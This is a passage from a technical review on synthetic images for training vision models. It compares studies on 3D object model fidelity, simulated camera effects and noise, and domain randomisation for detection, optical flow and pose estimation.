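The artists estimated that fixing holes or mesh noise takes 6.8 hours regardless of severity, because the artist builds a new model. Lighting and texture flaws take 4 to 8 hours, depending on severity. If these figures are per model, as they appear to be, rebuilding all 16 noisy models would take about 109 hours. Rebuilding only the pitcher, the meat tin and the coffee would take about 20 hours and might recover most of the lost performance, but the developer needs real test photographs to know which three to choose.

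Sudhakar and colleagues recommend fixing baked light and severe noise or blur first, and consider fixing holes a poor use of an artist's time. The advice about holes fits the matched photographs but not the other two datasets, where the worst holes lowered performance by 12 and 10 points. Baked light lowered performance by 9 points on the matched photographs but only about 4 on the others. The clean renders did not match the lighting in those other photographs either, so baked light took away less of an advantage.

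Training on clean models gave scores of 67.2 on YCB-In-the-Wild, which mostly shows single, unobstructed objects against varied backgrounds, and 37.8 on YCB-Video, which shows groups of objects that often hide one another. These tests are harder for any detector, so the drop from 81.9 is not entirely a sim-to-real gap. Sudhakar and colleagues do not report how a detector trained on real photographs would have scored on them. Part of the drop also comes from scene content, because the renders showed only one table in one room.

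Training on a digital twin does not guarantee good results in a more complicated setting. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports an mAP of 6.9 for 3D object detection on the road after training on simulator renders of reconstructed driving scenes, compared with 37.6 after training on real images of the same scenes. The renders differed from the real images in many ways besides the object models, so these results don't show how much of the loss the object models caused.

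### Detail, shape and texture

Models can also have too little detail, especially when they come from different libraries. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, trained detectors on renders of 15 types of military vehicle. One vehicle's model had 625 polygons and another's had 12,261. The number of polygons correlated strongly with how accurately the detector classified a vehicle. The detector also predicted several of the vehicles with the most detailed models too often.

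Eker and colleagues then simplified every model to about 1,000 polygons, which removed antennas and turned grenade launchers into textured cubes. With the strongest simplification, average mAP over six runs fell from 35.1 to 29.6 for one detector and from 34.9 to 29.6 for another. But the errors became more evenly spread. When the team simplified only the detailed models, accuracy rose for the vehicles whose crude models it had left unchanged. A good model of one class can thus reduce accuracy for another class whose model is worse. Eker and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the crude models, but caution that texture or accuracy of shape may matter more than polygon count.

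Game objects tend to have more realistic shapes than surfaces. Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation*, measured this with people, vehicles and other street objects from a simple virtual city that one person had built in a day. A classifier given only silhouettes distinguished real objects from synthetic ones with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the surfaces visible, accuracy was 95.1%. The silhouettes differed partly because people had traced the real ones by hand.

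Surface textures that make an object recognizable as a render can still be useful for training. Saleh and colleagues trained another classifier to name the synthetic objects. With silhouettes alone, its accuracy fell from 89.2% on synthetic objects to 81.0% on real ones. With textures, accuracy fell more, from 94.2% to 83.7%, but was still higher on real objects than with silhouettes alone.

One study used the difference between shape and texture to improve pixel labelling on Cityscapes. One network labelled background such as road and vegetation, while a detection network, which was expected to rely more on shape, handled objects. Together they reached an mIoU of 38.0, against 32.8 for a single network trained on the same two synthetic datasets and 31.3 for one trained on game images alone. Shape doesn't explain the whole gain, because the detection network also had a larger backbone, and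 the same division of labour raised the score from 56.2 to 60.0 when everything was trained on real photographs, where no texture is unrealistic. Ruis and Liezenga (2024) point out that reliance on texture also differs between network architectures.

### Models reconstructed or generated by AI

Developers can now avoid much of the manual modelling. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making models of 32 industrial parts, such as screws, washers and pneumatic fittings. For each method, they rendered 4,000 images, trained the same detector six times and tested it on 508 real photographs, measuring mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

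| Shape | Texture | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Manual CAD model | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Manual CAD model | Materials set by hand | 92.5 |
| Manual CAD model | Generated by MeshyAI from one photograph | 85.9 |
| Scanned with Gaussian splatting | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Scanned with Gaussian splatting | From the scan | 86.6 |
| Generated by TRELLIS | Generated by TRELLIS | 86.8 |

Gaussian splatting represents an object as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts their position, shape, opacity and colour until they reproduce a set of photographs. Other software then turns the cloud into a mesh. TRELLIS is a generative model that produces shape and texture from one or a few photographs, so its versions of any sides not shown in them are guesses.

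The scanned shapes were nearly as good as the CAD models. With random materials on both, the scans scored only 2.3 points lower, although a clean-up had already removed noise from them. The scanned textures were much worse, and replacing them with random materials added 6.2 points. Araya-Martinez and colleagues attribute this to lighting baked into the textures during the scan. That is plausible, but random materials also improved the CAD models by 2.6 points over careful manual ones, so part of the gain probably comes from the variety of materials.

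Texture seems to be the weak point of generated models too. Putting an AI-generated texture on an exact CAD shape gave 85.9, slightly less than generating the whole object. The comparison did not include generated shapes with random materials, which would have tested this directly.

Random materials suit screws and washers, which a detector can recognise by shape and size, just as random textures helped with the plain industrial parts of T-LESS. Random materials would be a poor choice for the pudding and gelatin boxes, which differ mainly in what is printed on them. Generators still make mistakes with print. *AssetGen* (2026), which presents a competing system, shows examples where TRELLIS's successor garbled the letters on one object and distorted the fingers on another, even with a million polygons per model.

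The shape accuracy a robot needs also depends on its task. *Comparative Evaluation of 3D Reconstruction Methods for Object Pose Estimation* (2024) replaced CAD models with reconstructions in pose-estimation systems. Accuracy fell by a fairly small amount on a tolerant measure, which might be enough for navigation, but by a large amount on the stricter measures relevant to handling objects. In *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026), a robot had far fewer possible grasps when it used reconstructed meshes. As long as enough grasps remained, the final success rate with a good pose estimator was almost as high as before.

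## Simulating the camera

Accurate lighting and object models determine the light that reaches a camera, but not the image it stores. A real lens blurs and bends the light, the sensor adds noise, and software in the camera corrects and compresses the result. Renderers usually assume an ideal pinhole camera and skip these steps. *SS-SFR* (2024), which measured the sharpness of Virtual KITTI's renders, identifies missing lens simulation as a considerable difference between driving simulators and reality. Developers can add most of the missing steps to finished renders with little computation, which makes the camera one of the easiest parts of a synthetic image to improve.

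### What a camera does to light

The effects below appear roughly in the order in which they occur.

- **Lens blur** spreads each point of the scene over several pixels and softens edges.
- **Distortion** bends straight lines, mostly near the borders of the picture.
- **Vignetting** darkens the corners.
- **Chromatic aberration** occurs because glass bends different colours by different amounts. The red, green and blue images don't quite line up, which leaves coloured fringes along sharp edges.
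- **Exposure** sets how much light the sensor collects. With too much, bright areas turn pure white. With too little, noise hides the dark areas.
- **Noise** makes pixels differ even when they receive the same light.
- **Colour-filter interpolation**, or demosaicing, fills in missing colours. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This softens edges and can produce false colours.
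- **White balance and the tone curve** change the whole picture. White balance scales the colours so that white objects look white. The tone curve, often a power function with an exponent called gamma, brightens dark areas more than light ones.
- **Sharpening** exaggerates the contrast at edges and can leave halos around objects.
- **Compression** discards fine detail and can leave visible blocks.

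### Noise and low light

Even a perfect sensor produces noise, because photons arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N = √N. A pixel that collects 100 photons has a ratio of 10, and one that collects 10,000 has a ratio of 100.

The sensor's electronics add read noise, whose size r doesn't depend on the amount of light. Read noise and shot noise are independent, so their variances add, and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N/√(N + r²). If r is equivalent to 5 photons, the ratio is still almost 100 at 10,000 photons, but it falls from 10 to 8.9 at 100 photons and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons.

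A clean render is therefore least realistic in the dark. In daylight, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons fluctuates by about 1%, and a render that leaves out this noise is nearly correct. At night, the same surface might deliver only 100 photons. The camera can amplify the signal a hundredfold to restore the brightness, but this amplifies the noise too, and the pixel fluctuates by about 11%.

The stage at which the developer adds noise also matters. In a camera, noise enters before the colour-filter interpolation, which spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours and to other colours. Hellwich et al. (2019) therefore convert synthetic images to a camera's raw format, add noise there and then process them as a camera would. *Hybrid Event Frame Sensors* (2025) describes such a conversion, which undoes the tone curve, the colour correction and the white balance, adds noise that depends on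 the light level, and rounds the values to the sensor's bit depth. A simpler method adds independent random noise of equal strength to every pixel of the finished image. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025), for example, does this to renders of traffic signs and lights.

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) tested how much the noise model matters for detecting people in low light. The study simulated dark raw images in two ways, one with physically based noise and one that only reduced the brightness of each pixel, and compared a detector's scores on them with its scores on real dark photographs. For several measures, including mAP, the simulated and real scores were statistically indistinguishable only when the simulation included noise. This supports modelling noise when simulated images are used to test detectors in low light, but it doesn't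 show that training on such images helps.

A simulated night can have flaws other than missing noise. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a Dutch road intersection in a game engine and tested detectors trained on COCO photographs on both real video and renders of the intersection. From day to night, a small detector's average precision fell from 67 to 64 on the real video, but from 55 to 36 on the renders. The simulated night was too hard, whereas one would expect it to be too easy if missing noise were the main flaw. It isn't clear from the experiment which part of the simulation was responsible.

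### Adding camera effects to renders

In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018), Carlson, Skinner and colleagues tested whether adding camera effects to rendered images makes them better training data for a car detector. They took 2,975 images each from Virtual KITTI and the game Grand Theft Auto (GTA) and made a copy of every image with a random amount of either one camera effect or all five. They trained Faster R-CNN on the originals and copies together, then tested it on 1,480 KITTI photographs, measuring average precision for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

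| Effect added | Virtual KITTI | GTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Chromatic aberration | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| Blur | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| Exposure | 57.4 | 48.0 |
| Noise | 58.6 | 48.1 |
| Colour shift | 58.6 | 48.6 |
| All five | 61.9 | 51.2 |

Every effect helped on both datasets. On Virtual KITTI, the five separate gains add up to 22.4 points, but using all five effects together gained only 7.3, compared with 6.5 for chromatic aberration alone. Their benefits must overlap heavily. Perhaps the exact flaw matters little because almost any disturbance makes the network rely less on the renders' perfect edges.

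The set-up may also explain part of the gain. The altered copies doubled the training set, and because every network made ten passes through its data, they doubled the number of training steps too. Carlson and colleagues also seem to have tuned the strength of the effects on the KITTI photographs that they used for testing, which would inflate the results. But longer training can't explain the whole gain, because training on the 2,975 Virtual KITTI images and their altered copies gave a better score than the 58.3 from training on all 21,000 or so original images. On that full set, adding random rotation, scaling and cropping lowered the score by 3.1 points, and adding plain Gaussian noise lowered it by 1.3.

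GTA looks more realistic than Virtual KITTI but scored lower both with and without camera effects. Carlson and colleagues attribute this mostly to layout, since Virtual KITTI copies KITTI's own streets. With all five effects, the full Virtual KITTI set scored 62.5, about the same as 2,975 unaltered photographs from Cityscapes (62.7).

Adding chromatic aberration and adding blur both helped more than adding noise, even though missing noise is an obvious flaw of clean renders. The most obvious difference between renders and photographs may therefore not be the one a developer should fix first.

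In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) found even less benefit from noise. They simulated an indoor course of traffic cones for a small self-driving vehicle and changed one part of the simulation at a time. For each version, they measured how closely a detector's performance on renders matched its performance on photographs. They did the same for pixel labelling with images from GTA and Cityscapes.

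Simulated noise hardly affected the trained networks, although it was about five times as strong as in the real images. Colour-filter interpolation, tested only on the cones, also made little difference. Lens distortion and white balance mattered more. Leaving out lens distortion made the cone renders much less realistic, as measured with a detector trained on photographs, because it changed the shape of cones near the image border. The real camera's white balance was wrong, and a detector trained on correctly balanced renders performed very differently on its photographs.

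Matching the renders' colours to the real camera did not always help. Giving GTA renders the average colours of Cityscapes made them slightly better for testing a network trained on photographs, but worse for training a new one. Elmquist and colleagues relate this to the variety of the data.

These results may be compatible with Carlson's. The photographs in the 2022 study contained little noise, partly because averaging four pixels into one halves independent noise, and Elmquist and colleagues had shrunk the photographs. They also applied noise of the same strength to every image, while Carlson and colleagues varied the strength at random. If camera effects help mainly by adding variety, noise of a fixed strength would help little. Rüter's finding that colour changes during training improve transfer to real images fits this explanation.

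### Changing from one camera to another

*Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) compares the drop in detection performance from renders to photographs with the drop between photographs from different cameras. Liu and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN from scratch on 3,000 images from each of six datasets. KITTI, Cityscapes and BDD consist of photographs, and those in BDD come from many different cameras. SYNTHIA is rasterised and Synscapes is path-traced. Liu and colleagues made the sixth dataset with their own software, ISETAuto, which traces light through a simulated multi-element lens onto a model of a real automotive sensor. The scores are average precision for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

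| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 89.5 | 25.4 | 35.3 |
| BDD | 67.5 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Cityscapes | 64.7 | 42.3 | 69.6 |
| SYNTHIA | 30.7 | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| Synscapes | 38.9 | 30.6 | 41.6 |
| ISETAuto | 61.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 |

A network trained on ISETAuto renders did almost as well on KITTI as networks trained on photographs from BDD or Cityscapes, and it did better on BDD than networks trained on photographs from KITTI or Cityscapes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network transfers from the renders to photographs about as well as from one camera's photographs to another's.

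This conclusion does not extend to SYNTHIA or Synscapes, so path tracing alone isn't enough. It also depends on including the networks trained on KITTI. The network trained on ISETAuto scored 79.9 on held-out ISETAuto renders and on average 24 points less on the three sets of photographs. The average drop from one set of photographs to another was 26 points, but most of this comes from the networks trained on KITTI, whose labels leave out small cars. For networks trained on BDD or Cityscapes, the average drop was 9 points, so by this measure going from renders to photographs still lowers the score considerably more than a typical change of camera.

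The comparison doesn't isolate the simulated camera's contribution, because the synthetic datasets also contain different streets and cars. Liu and colleagues therefore used ISETAuto to vary the camera alone. Some changes had little effect. Networks trained on raw images from sensors with different colour filters, or none, scored within a point of one another. Two sensible methods of setting exposure gave scores within about two points of each other.

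Other camera changes had large effects. Training on renders with 1.5-micrometre pixels gave a score of 57.5 on the high-resolution photographs of Cityscapes, compared with 45.0 for 6-micrometre pixels. A network trained on 8-bit monochrome raw images dropped from 78.6 to 62.3 when tested on 10-bit ones. Networks did about equally well with a range of tone curves when training and test images used the same one, but they transferred poorly between curves whose exponents differed by more than 0.1.

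The tone curve matters, but in the digital-twin experiment by Sudhakar and colleagues, cutting the exposure to a tenth barely affected the detector. A likely reason for the difference is that a network's internal normalisation can largely undo a uniform change in brightness, but not a change in the relation between dark and bright areas. Developers should therefore match the real camera's resolution, bit depth and tone curve before simulating subtle lens flaws.

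The effect of colour-filter interpolation also depends on bit depth. With 8-bit colour images, the network scored 37.5 on raw sensor data and 80.0 after interpolation. With 10-bit images, interpolation made no significant difference. So whether a developer can leave out one part of the camera may depend on how the other parts work.

### Tasks that match two images

Camera flaws and realism have a different effect on tasks that compare two images, such as optical flow and stereo vision, which estimates distance from the pictures of two cameras side by side. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow Estimation?*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) studied which properties of synthetic images matter for these tasks.

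Optical flow error is the average error in pixels, so lower is better. A network trained on chairs pasted onto photographs had an error of 16.2 on KITTI. Training on FlyingThings3D, a more varied dataset of 3D objects with realistic lighting, gave 18.3, and training on random polygons and ellipses that moved, turned and changed shape gave 15.0. The lowest error, 11.1, came from training on a crude synthetic street with blocks and cylinders for buildings. The scene made little sense as traffic, but it had KITTI's general layout and the forward motion of a camera on a car.

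Mayer and colleagues also rendered the chairs in 3D with three kinds of lighting and tested the networks on Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film. The error was 4.41 without shading, 4.16 with fixed shading and 4.22 with ray-traced shadows and highlights. Shading gives the network more detail to follow on plain surfaces, but realistic lighting did not reduce the error further. Because Sintel is rendered, this is weaker evidence about real footage than the results on KITTI.

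Imitating the camera helped more clearly. Mayer and colleagues continued training a stereo network on FlyingThings3D images with simulated colour-filter artefacts, which improved its result on KITTI by 5% compared with clean images. The true benefit may be larger, because the artefacts mostly affect object outlines, where KITTI has no reference distances. In another test, they imitated the blur and strong colours of a stereo camera that had cheap wide-angle lenses. The resulting depth maps showed finer detail, especially near the image borders, but this improvement could only be judged by eye because there were no reference distances for this camera.

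Matching may need less realism than recognition because the network can compare its two input images directly and only has to find where a patch of one appears in the other. A recognition network receives only one image and has to compare it with what it learned in training, so a change in colour or texture can mislead it. In matching, a colour cast that affects both images equally leaves the answer unchanged. Noise does affect the answer because it differs between the two images, and blur removes the small details that the network has to match. This may be why colour-filter artefacts mattered in the stereo experiment but not for detecting cones.

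A test with Virtual KITTI 2 supports this explanation. NAVER LABS Europe's *Announcing Virtual KITTI 2* reports that a stereo network gave similar results on KITTI's photographs and their synthetic copies. Changes in lighting did not affect its results, but fog and rain, which hide detail, did.

### Random flaws or a copy of the real camera

A developer can either vary the simulated camera at random or copy a particular camera closely. Hagelskjær and Buch (2020), in *Bridging the Reality Gap for Pose Estimation Networks using Sensor-Based Domain Randomization*, chose random variation for a system that estimates object poses from colour and depth. They trained it on the BOP Challenge's path-traced images, whose depth measurements have no sensor noise. Real depth sensors make complicated errors, particularly on shiny surfaces, and a developer rarely knows the surface properties well enough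 to predict them. Hagelskjær and Buch therefore aimed for noise that causes similar errors in pose estimation, even if the noise is inaccurate. On four BOP datasets, their system outperformed the other methods trained on the same synthetic images. However, most of those methods used only colour images, and the network design was also new, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

Simulating a specific camera requires measurements of that device. *SNIC* (2025) presents noise models for four cameras, with separate settings for each colour channel and light sensitivity. It tests them by running a denoising network on images with simulated and real noise and comparing the remaining error. For iPhone sensors, the new models reduced the difference between simulated and real noise by 54 to 64%, compared with published models that use only photon noise and constant noise. *Scenario-Driven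 Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Visual Perception Evaluation* uses a virtual camera that earlier experiments had validated against real ones for focal length, distortion, vignetting and response to light. These checks show that the simulated camera is accurate, but they do not show that training a detector on its images will improve performance.

The noise of less common sensors can be harder to imitate. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that data from CARLA's simulated event camera is not an adequate substitute for real recordings when training object detectors. It lists missing noise and overly regular timing among the differences.

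Simulating a camera accurately is most likely to be worth the effort for low-light work, where noise is strong, and for tests that must predict how one particular camera will perform. Calibration is laborious because it needs careful lighting and stable conditions. The simulation can also go out of date. *SNIC* warns that the iPhone's image processing is a black box that a software update may change.

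## What the scenes contain and how much they vary

Better lighting, object models and simulated cameras make an image more accurate, but they can't add anything missing from the scene. A perfectly rendered virtual town could have 80 car models in its streets and no one in a wheelchair. A detector trained there might find only the upper body of a real wheelchair user, or label the wheelchair as a bicycle. Tracing more light paths per pixel or rendering a million more images of the same town would not help.

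The usual scores would barely reflect a failure to detect wheelchair users. If a real test set contains 2,000 pedestrians and 10 of them use wheelchairs, missing all 10 lowers recall by half a percentage point. The arrangement of objects also matters. If every car in a simulated town is parked neatly, the detector has no examples from which to learn what a car looks like halfway up a kerb.

Real generators can be just as limited. The street-scene generator in *Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018) had 74 car models but only 20 pedestrians and 5 bicycles.

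### How domain randomisation works

No developer can model every real street. Domain randomisation instead varies the virtual scenes so widely that real ones should fall somewhere within the range. A typical generator repeats these steps for every image:

1. It places a random number of target objects at random positions and angles.
2. It adds distractors, which are objects the network should learn to ignore.
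3. It gives each surface a random colour, pattern or material.
4. It places a random number of lamps and varies their position and strength.
5. It moves the camera within a set range, renders the image and saves the labels.

Ordinary augmentation changes only the finished image. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that domain randomisation changes the scene before rendering, so if it moves a lamp, the shadows move too.

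*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as a training loss. Let x stand for the properties that matter for the task, such as an object's position, and e for those that don't, such as its texture. The renderer turns them into an image o(x, e) with label y. If x and e together determine the label, training minimises

L = 𝔼ₑ 𝔼ₓ [ℓ(o(x, e), y)]

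where ℓ is the loss on one image and 𝔼 is the average over random draws. If red cubes are as common as red cones, the network can't reduce this average by relying on redness, so it has to use shape.

Randomising a property of the scene only works if that property is irrelevant to the label. Randomising the colour of a traffic light's lamps, for example, would remove the information needed to label the light's state.

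The method also relies on the randomised range covering reality, and that coverage can fail in two ways. The developer may have left something out. For example, randomising textures won't add wheelchair users to scenes that contain only walking pedestrians. Or the range may include reality but cover it thinly. Suppose a generator varies ten independent properties, and real footage occupies half of each range. Only (1/2)¹⁰, or one image in 1,024, then resembles real footage in all ten respects, which is about 98 images out of 100,000. The network must learn mostly from partial matches, which is a drawback of very wide ranges. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wide variation can't guarantee good performance after deployment, because nobody can fully anticipate which variations will occur.

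According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually build a simulator and calibrate it to be close to the real environment before randomising it, so that the variations can cover real conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes two refinements from robot control. One uses real-world data to adjust the ranges of variation, and the other makes the simulated environments gradually harder.

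### Blocks on a table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, on a table from one webcam image. They did not aim for photorealism, and every surface had a random flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. But they kept the geometry close to the real set-up. The table had a fixed height, and the virtual camera stayed inside a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position.

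On 480 real images, the networks located the shapes with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right shape in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Training without distractors reduced accuracy the most, raising the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for a shape on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, while leaving out image noise had almost no effect. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the images shared fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. With 1,000 combinations, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, so adding new appearances helped more than adding new arrangements of the shapes.

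These shapes suit the method because their geometry identifies them completely. Cars vary more and appear against more complicated backgrounds.

### Cars in random scenes

Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, tried domain randomisation on cars. They took 36 downloaded car models, textured them with random photographs, and placed them among floating cones, spheres and other distractors against an unrelated photograph. They compared 100,000 of these images with 2,500 from Virtual KITTI as training data, testing on 500 KITTI photographs and measuring average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

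| Detector | Randomised scenes | Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Two detectors thus did better when trained on images that looked almost like cartoons than on a careful copy of KITTI's own streets, but the strongest detector did slightly worse. The test was fairly easy because it counted only cars more than 40 pixels high and almost entirely inside the frame. Tremblay and colleagues also stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off and reported the best result, so all six figures are probably somewhat too high.

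Varying the light and varying the textures both helped. In a separate series with another backbone, the full method scored 73.7. The score fell to 67.6 when the light was held fixed and to 69.0 when the random car textures were left out. Distractors added only about a point, far less than in the table-top experiment.

### Game images and variety per image

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) tested the opposite approach, with realistic images from a detailed but fixed world. They captured up to 200,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V and trained Faster R-CNN on them to find cars. They also trained the same detector on the Cityscapes photographs and tested both versions on all 7,481 labelled KITTI photographs.

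KITTI sorts cars into three difficulty levels. The easy level contains large, visible cars, and the hard level adds small and heavily hidden ones. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes photographs | 2,975 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |
| Game images | 10,000 | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| Game images | 50,000 | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
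| Game images | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

The detector did worse with 10,000 game images than with Cityscapes, even though that was more than three times the number of photographs. It did better with 50,000, about 17 times the number of photographs. On this test, it therefore took between 3 and 17 game images to match one photograph. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues attribute this to light, colour and texture varying less in the game than in reality. Training for longer on the 50,000 images lowered the score, so extra training steps alone do not explain why the larger set gave better results.

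The collection method may also have limited the variety of the images. The researchers could pause the game and save up to five versions of the same moment in different weather. If they had always saved five, the 200,000 images would contain only 40,000 arrangements of traffic.

The comparison somewhat favours the game images, because Johnson-Roberson and colleagues tightened their boxes using the game's depth and class buffers, but derived the Cityscapes boxes from that dataset's coarse outlines. Loose boxes lower the score at a threshold of 0.7. It is safer to conclude that each additional game image adds little, because that result comes from comparing game images with one another.

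### Random streets with rules

Prakash and colleagues, who included several of the researchers behind the floating cars, tried to combine variety with plausible streets. Their structured domain randomisation builds each scene in stages, described by this probability:

p(I, s, g, c, o) = p(I | s, g, c, o) × ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ) × ∏ p(cᵢ | g) × p(g | s) × p(s)

The generator follows the formula from right to left. It first picks a scenario s from about 20, such as a suburban four-lane road with a pavement. The scenario determines the range of global settings g, including the road's curves, the sun and the camera angle. From these settings, the generator creates parallel strips cᵢ for lanes, pavements and roadsides. It then places suitable objects oⱼ on each strip, with vehicles in lanes, pedestrians on pavements and houses at the side, and the engine renders the image I. In plain domain randomisation,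 an object's position does not depend on any strip, so a car can appear in mid-air against a photograph of a kitchen.

Prakash and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on about 7,500 KITTI photographs, again at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, direct copies only | 2,200 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| Virtual KITTI, full set | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
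| Game images | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Plain randomisation | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomisation | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structure mattered most for cars that were hard to detect, where it more than doubled the score. A distant car covers so few pixels that the detector needs the surrounding road to recognize it. Training on more images without structure did not make up for this missing context. On a smaller set of hard-to-detect cars, a detector trained on 1,000 structured images scored 43.7, while one trained on 100,000 unstructured images scored 25.6.

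The table also weakens the earlier case for plain randomisation. Tremblay and colleagues compared it with a small set of Virtual KITTI images. In the table, plain randomisation again beats a set of about that size by 7 points on easy cars, but it loses to the full Virtual KITTI by almost 14. Its earlier success may therefore have come partly from using 40 times as many images.

The three scores in the row for game images are identical to those in *Driving in the Matrix*, where the detector had a different backbone, VGG-16. Prakash and colleagues probably copied them, so part of the 10-point lead on hard cars may come from the backbone. They attribute the lead to layout, because roads and buildings in the game never move. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it.

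Plain and structured randomisation differ in more than object placement. The plain version covered cars with random photographs, while the structured one used realistic paint in nine standard colours. In a separate test, replacing only the 3D street with random flat backgrounds lowered the score, so context matters, but the largest drop in that series came from removing the random variation in colour saturation. Limiting the generator to rural scenes lowered the score on hard cars from 52.5 to 46.0, while urban scenes alone gave 51.9, almost as good as using every scene type. Prakash and colleagues ran these tests on the same KITTI photographs they used for their comparison with real training data, so their settings may suit KITTI particularly well.

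Nikolenko described structured randomisation as a first attempt and expected others to refine it. The method changed the field's direction, because earlier work on domain randomisation had assumed that synthetic images did not need to be realistic.

### Does variety matter more than realism?

Hofmeijer and colleagues report that, according to multiple studies, increasing variation often improves transfer to real images more than increasing visual realism does. They suggest that covering many possible conditions may matter more than reproducing one accurately. The claim is important for anyone with a limited budget, since variety is often cheaper than realism.

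*SynthRender and IRIS* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in support, one by Tremblay and colleagues and a 2025 comparison of generative AI with other methods for industrial images. The same team made the 2025 comparison and summarises it as showing that altering the pixels of finished images brings limited gains. The comparison is therefore evidence about retouching images rather than about the quality of the original rendering.

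A fair test would change only one of three things: the number of images, the arrangement of the scene or the realism of the surfaces. The main comparisons vary widely in how closely they meet this standard.

| Comparison | Number of images | Arrangement | Surfaces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation and small Virtual KITTI (Tremblay) | 100,000 and 2,500 | Random and copied from KITTI | Random photographs and realistic | Randomisation better with two of three detectors |
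| Plain and structured randomisation (Prakash) | 25,000 each | Random and street-like | Random photographs and realistic | Structured better by 28 points on hard cars |
| Structured randomisation and full Virtual KITTI (Prakash) | 25,000 and 21,000 | Varied streets and copied from KITTI | Realistic in both | Structured better by 12 points on hard cars |
| Random and hand-matched materials (Araya-Martinez) | 4,000 each | Same | Random and matched | Random better by 2 points |

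The study by Tremblay and colleagues changed everything at once, so it can't show that variety beats realism. The comparison between plain and structured randomisation used equal numbers of images, and the less realistic set performed much worse. The third comparison provides the best evidence that variety helps with street scenes. Virtual KITTI reproduces the streets used in the test, but a similar number of images from a generator that didn't copy those streets gave better results.

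Only the comparison of materials changes a single property. Its result favors variety, but both sets used path tracing and physically based materials. None of these studies compares varied scenes under crude lighting with repetitive scenes under accurate lighting for the same computing time.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of scene matters as much as the amount of variation. Hodaň and colleagues lost more accuracy by rendering warehouse products in a room unlike the test setting than they gained from better light simulation. Mayer and colleagues got their best optical flow results on KITTI by training on a crude street scene. These results support varying everything that doesn't identify the object, in scenes laid out like those where the system will work, but they don't justify neglecting realistic surfaces and light.

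### Industrial parts as an easy case

SynthRender is an open-source generator that applies domain randomisation inside a path tracer. On a public robotics dataset, a detector trained only on 4,000 of its images reached an mAP of 99.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 96.1 for the previous best method under the same conditions. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the detector's mAP was only 70.4. It located and classified nearly every object, but its bounding boxes often fitted the objects loosely. This may be good enough for counting parts but not for guiding a gripper.

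Araya-Martinez and colleagues also tested which kinds of variation helped on their own dataset of 32 screws, washers and other parts, the same parts they used to compare scanned and generated object models. The starting score, averaged over the stricter thresholds, was 74.4. Dropping the parts into place with a physics simulation helped more on its own than randomising both the colour and strength of the lamps. Together, these changes raised the score to 81.2. Varying the camera's internal settings brought it to 81.6, and randomising the materials brought it to 83.9.

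The effect of each change depended on the dataset. Coloured light raised the stricter score by 16.5 points on the robotics dataset but by only 3 on a set of car components. Also varying the lamps' strength helped with the car components but slightly lowered the score on the robotics dataset.

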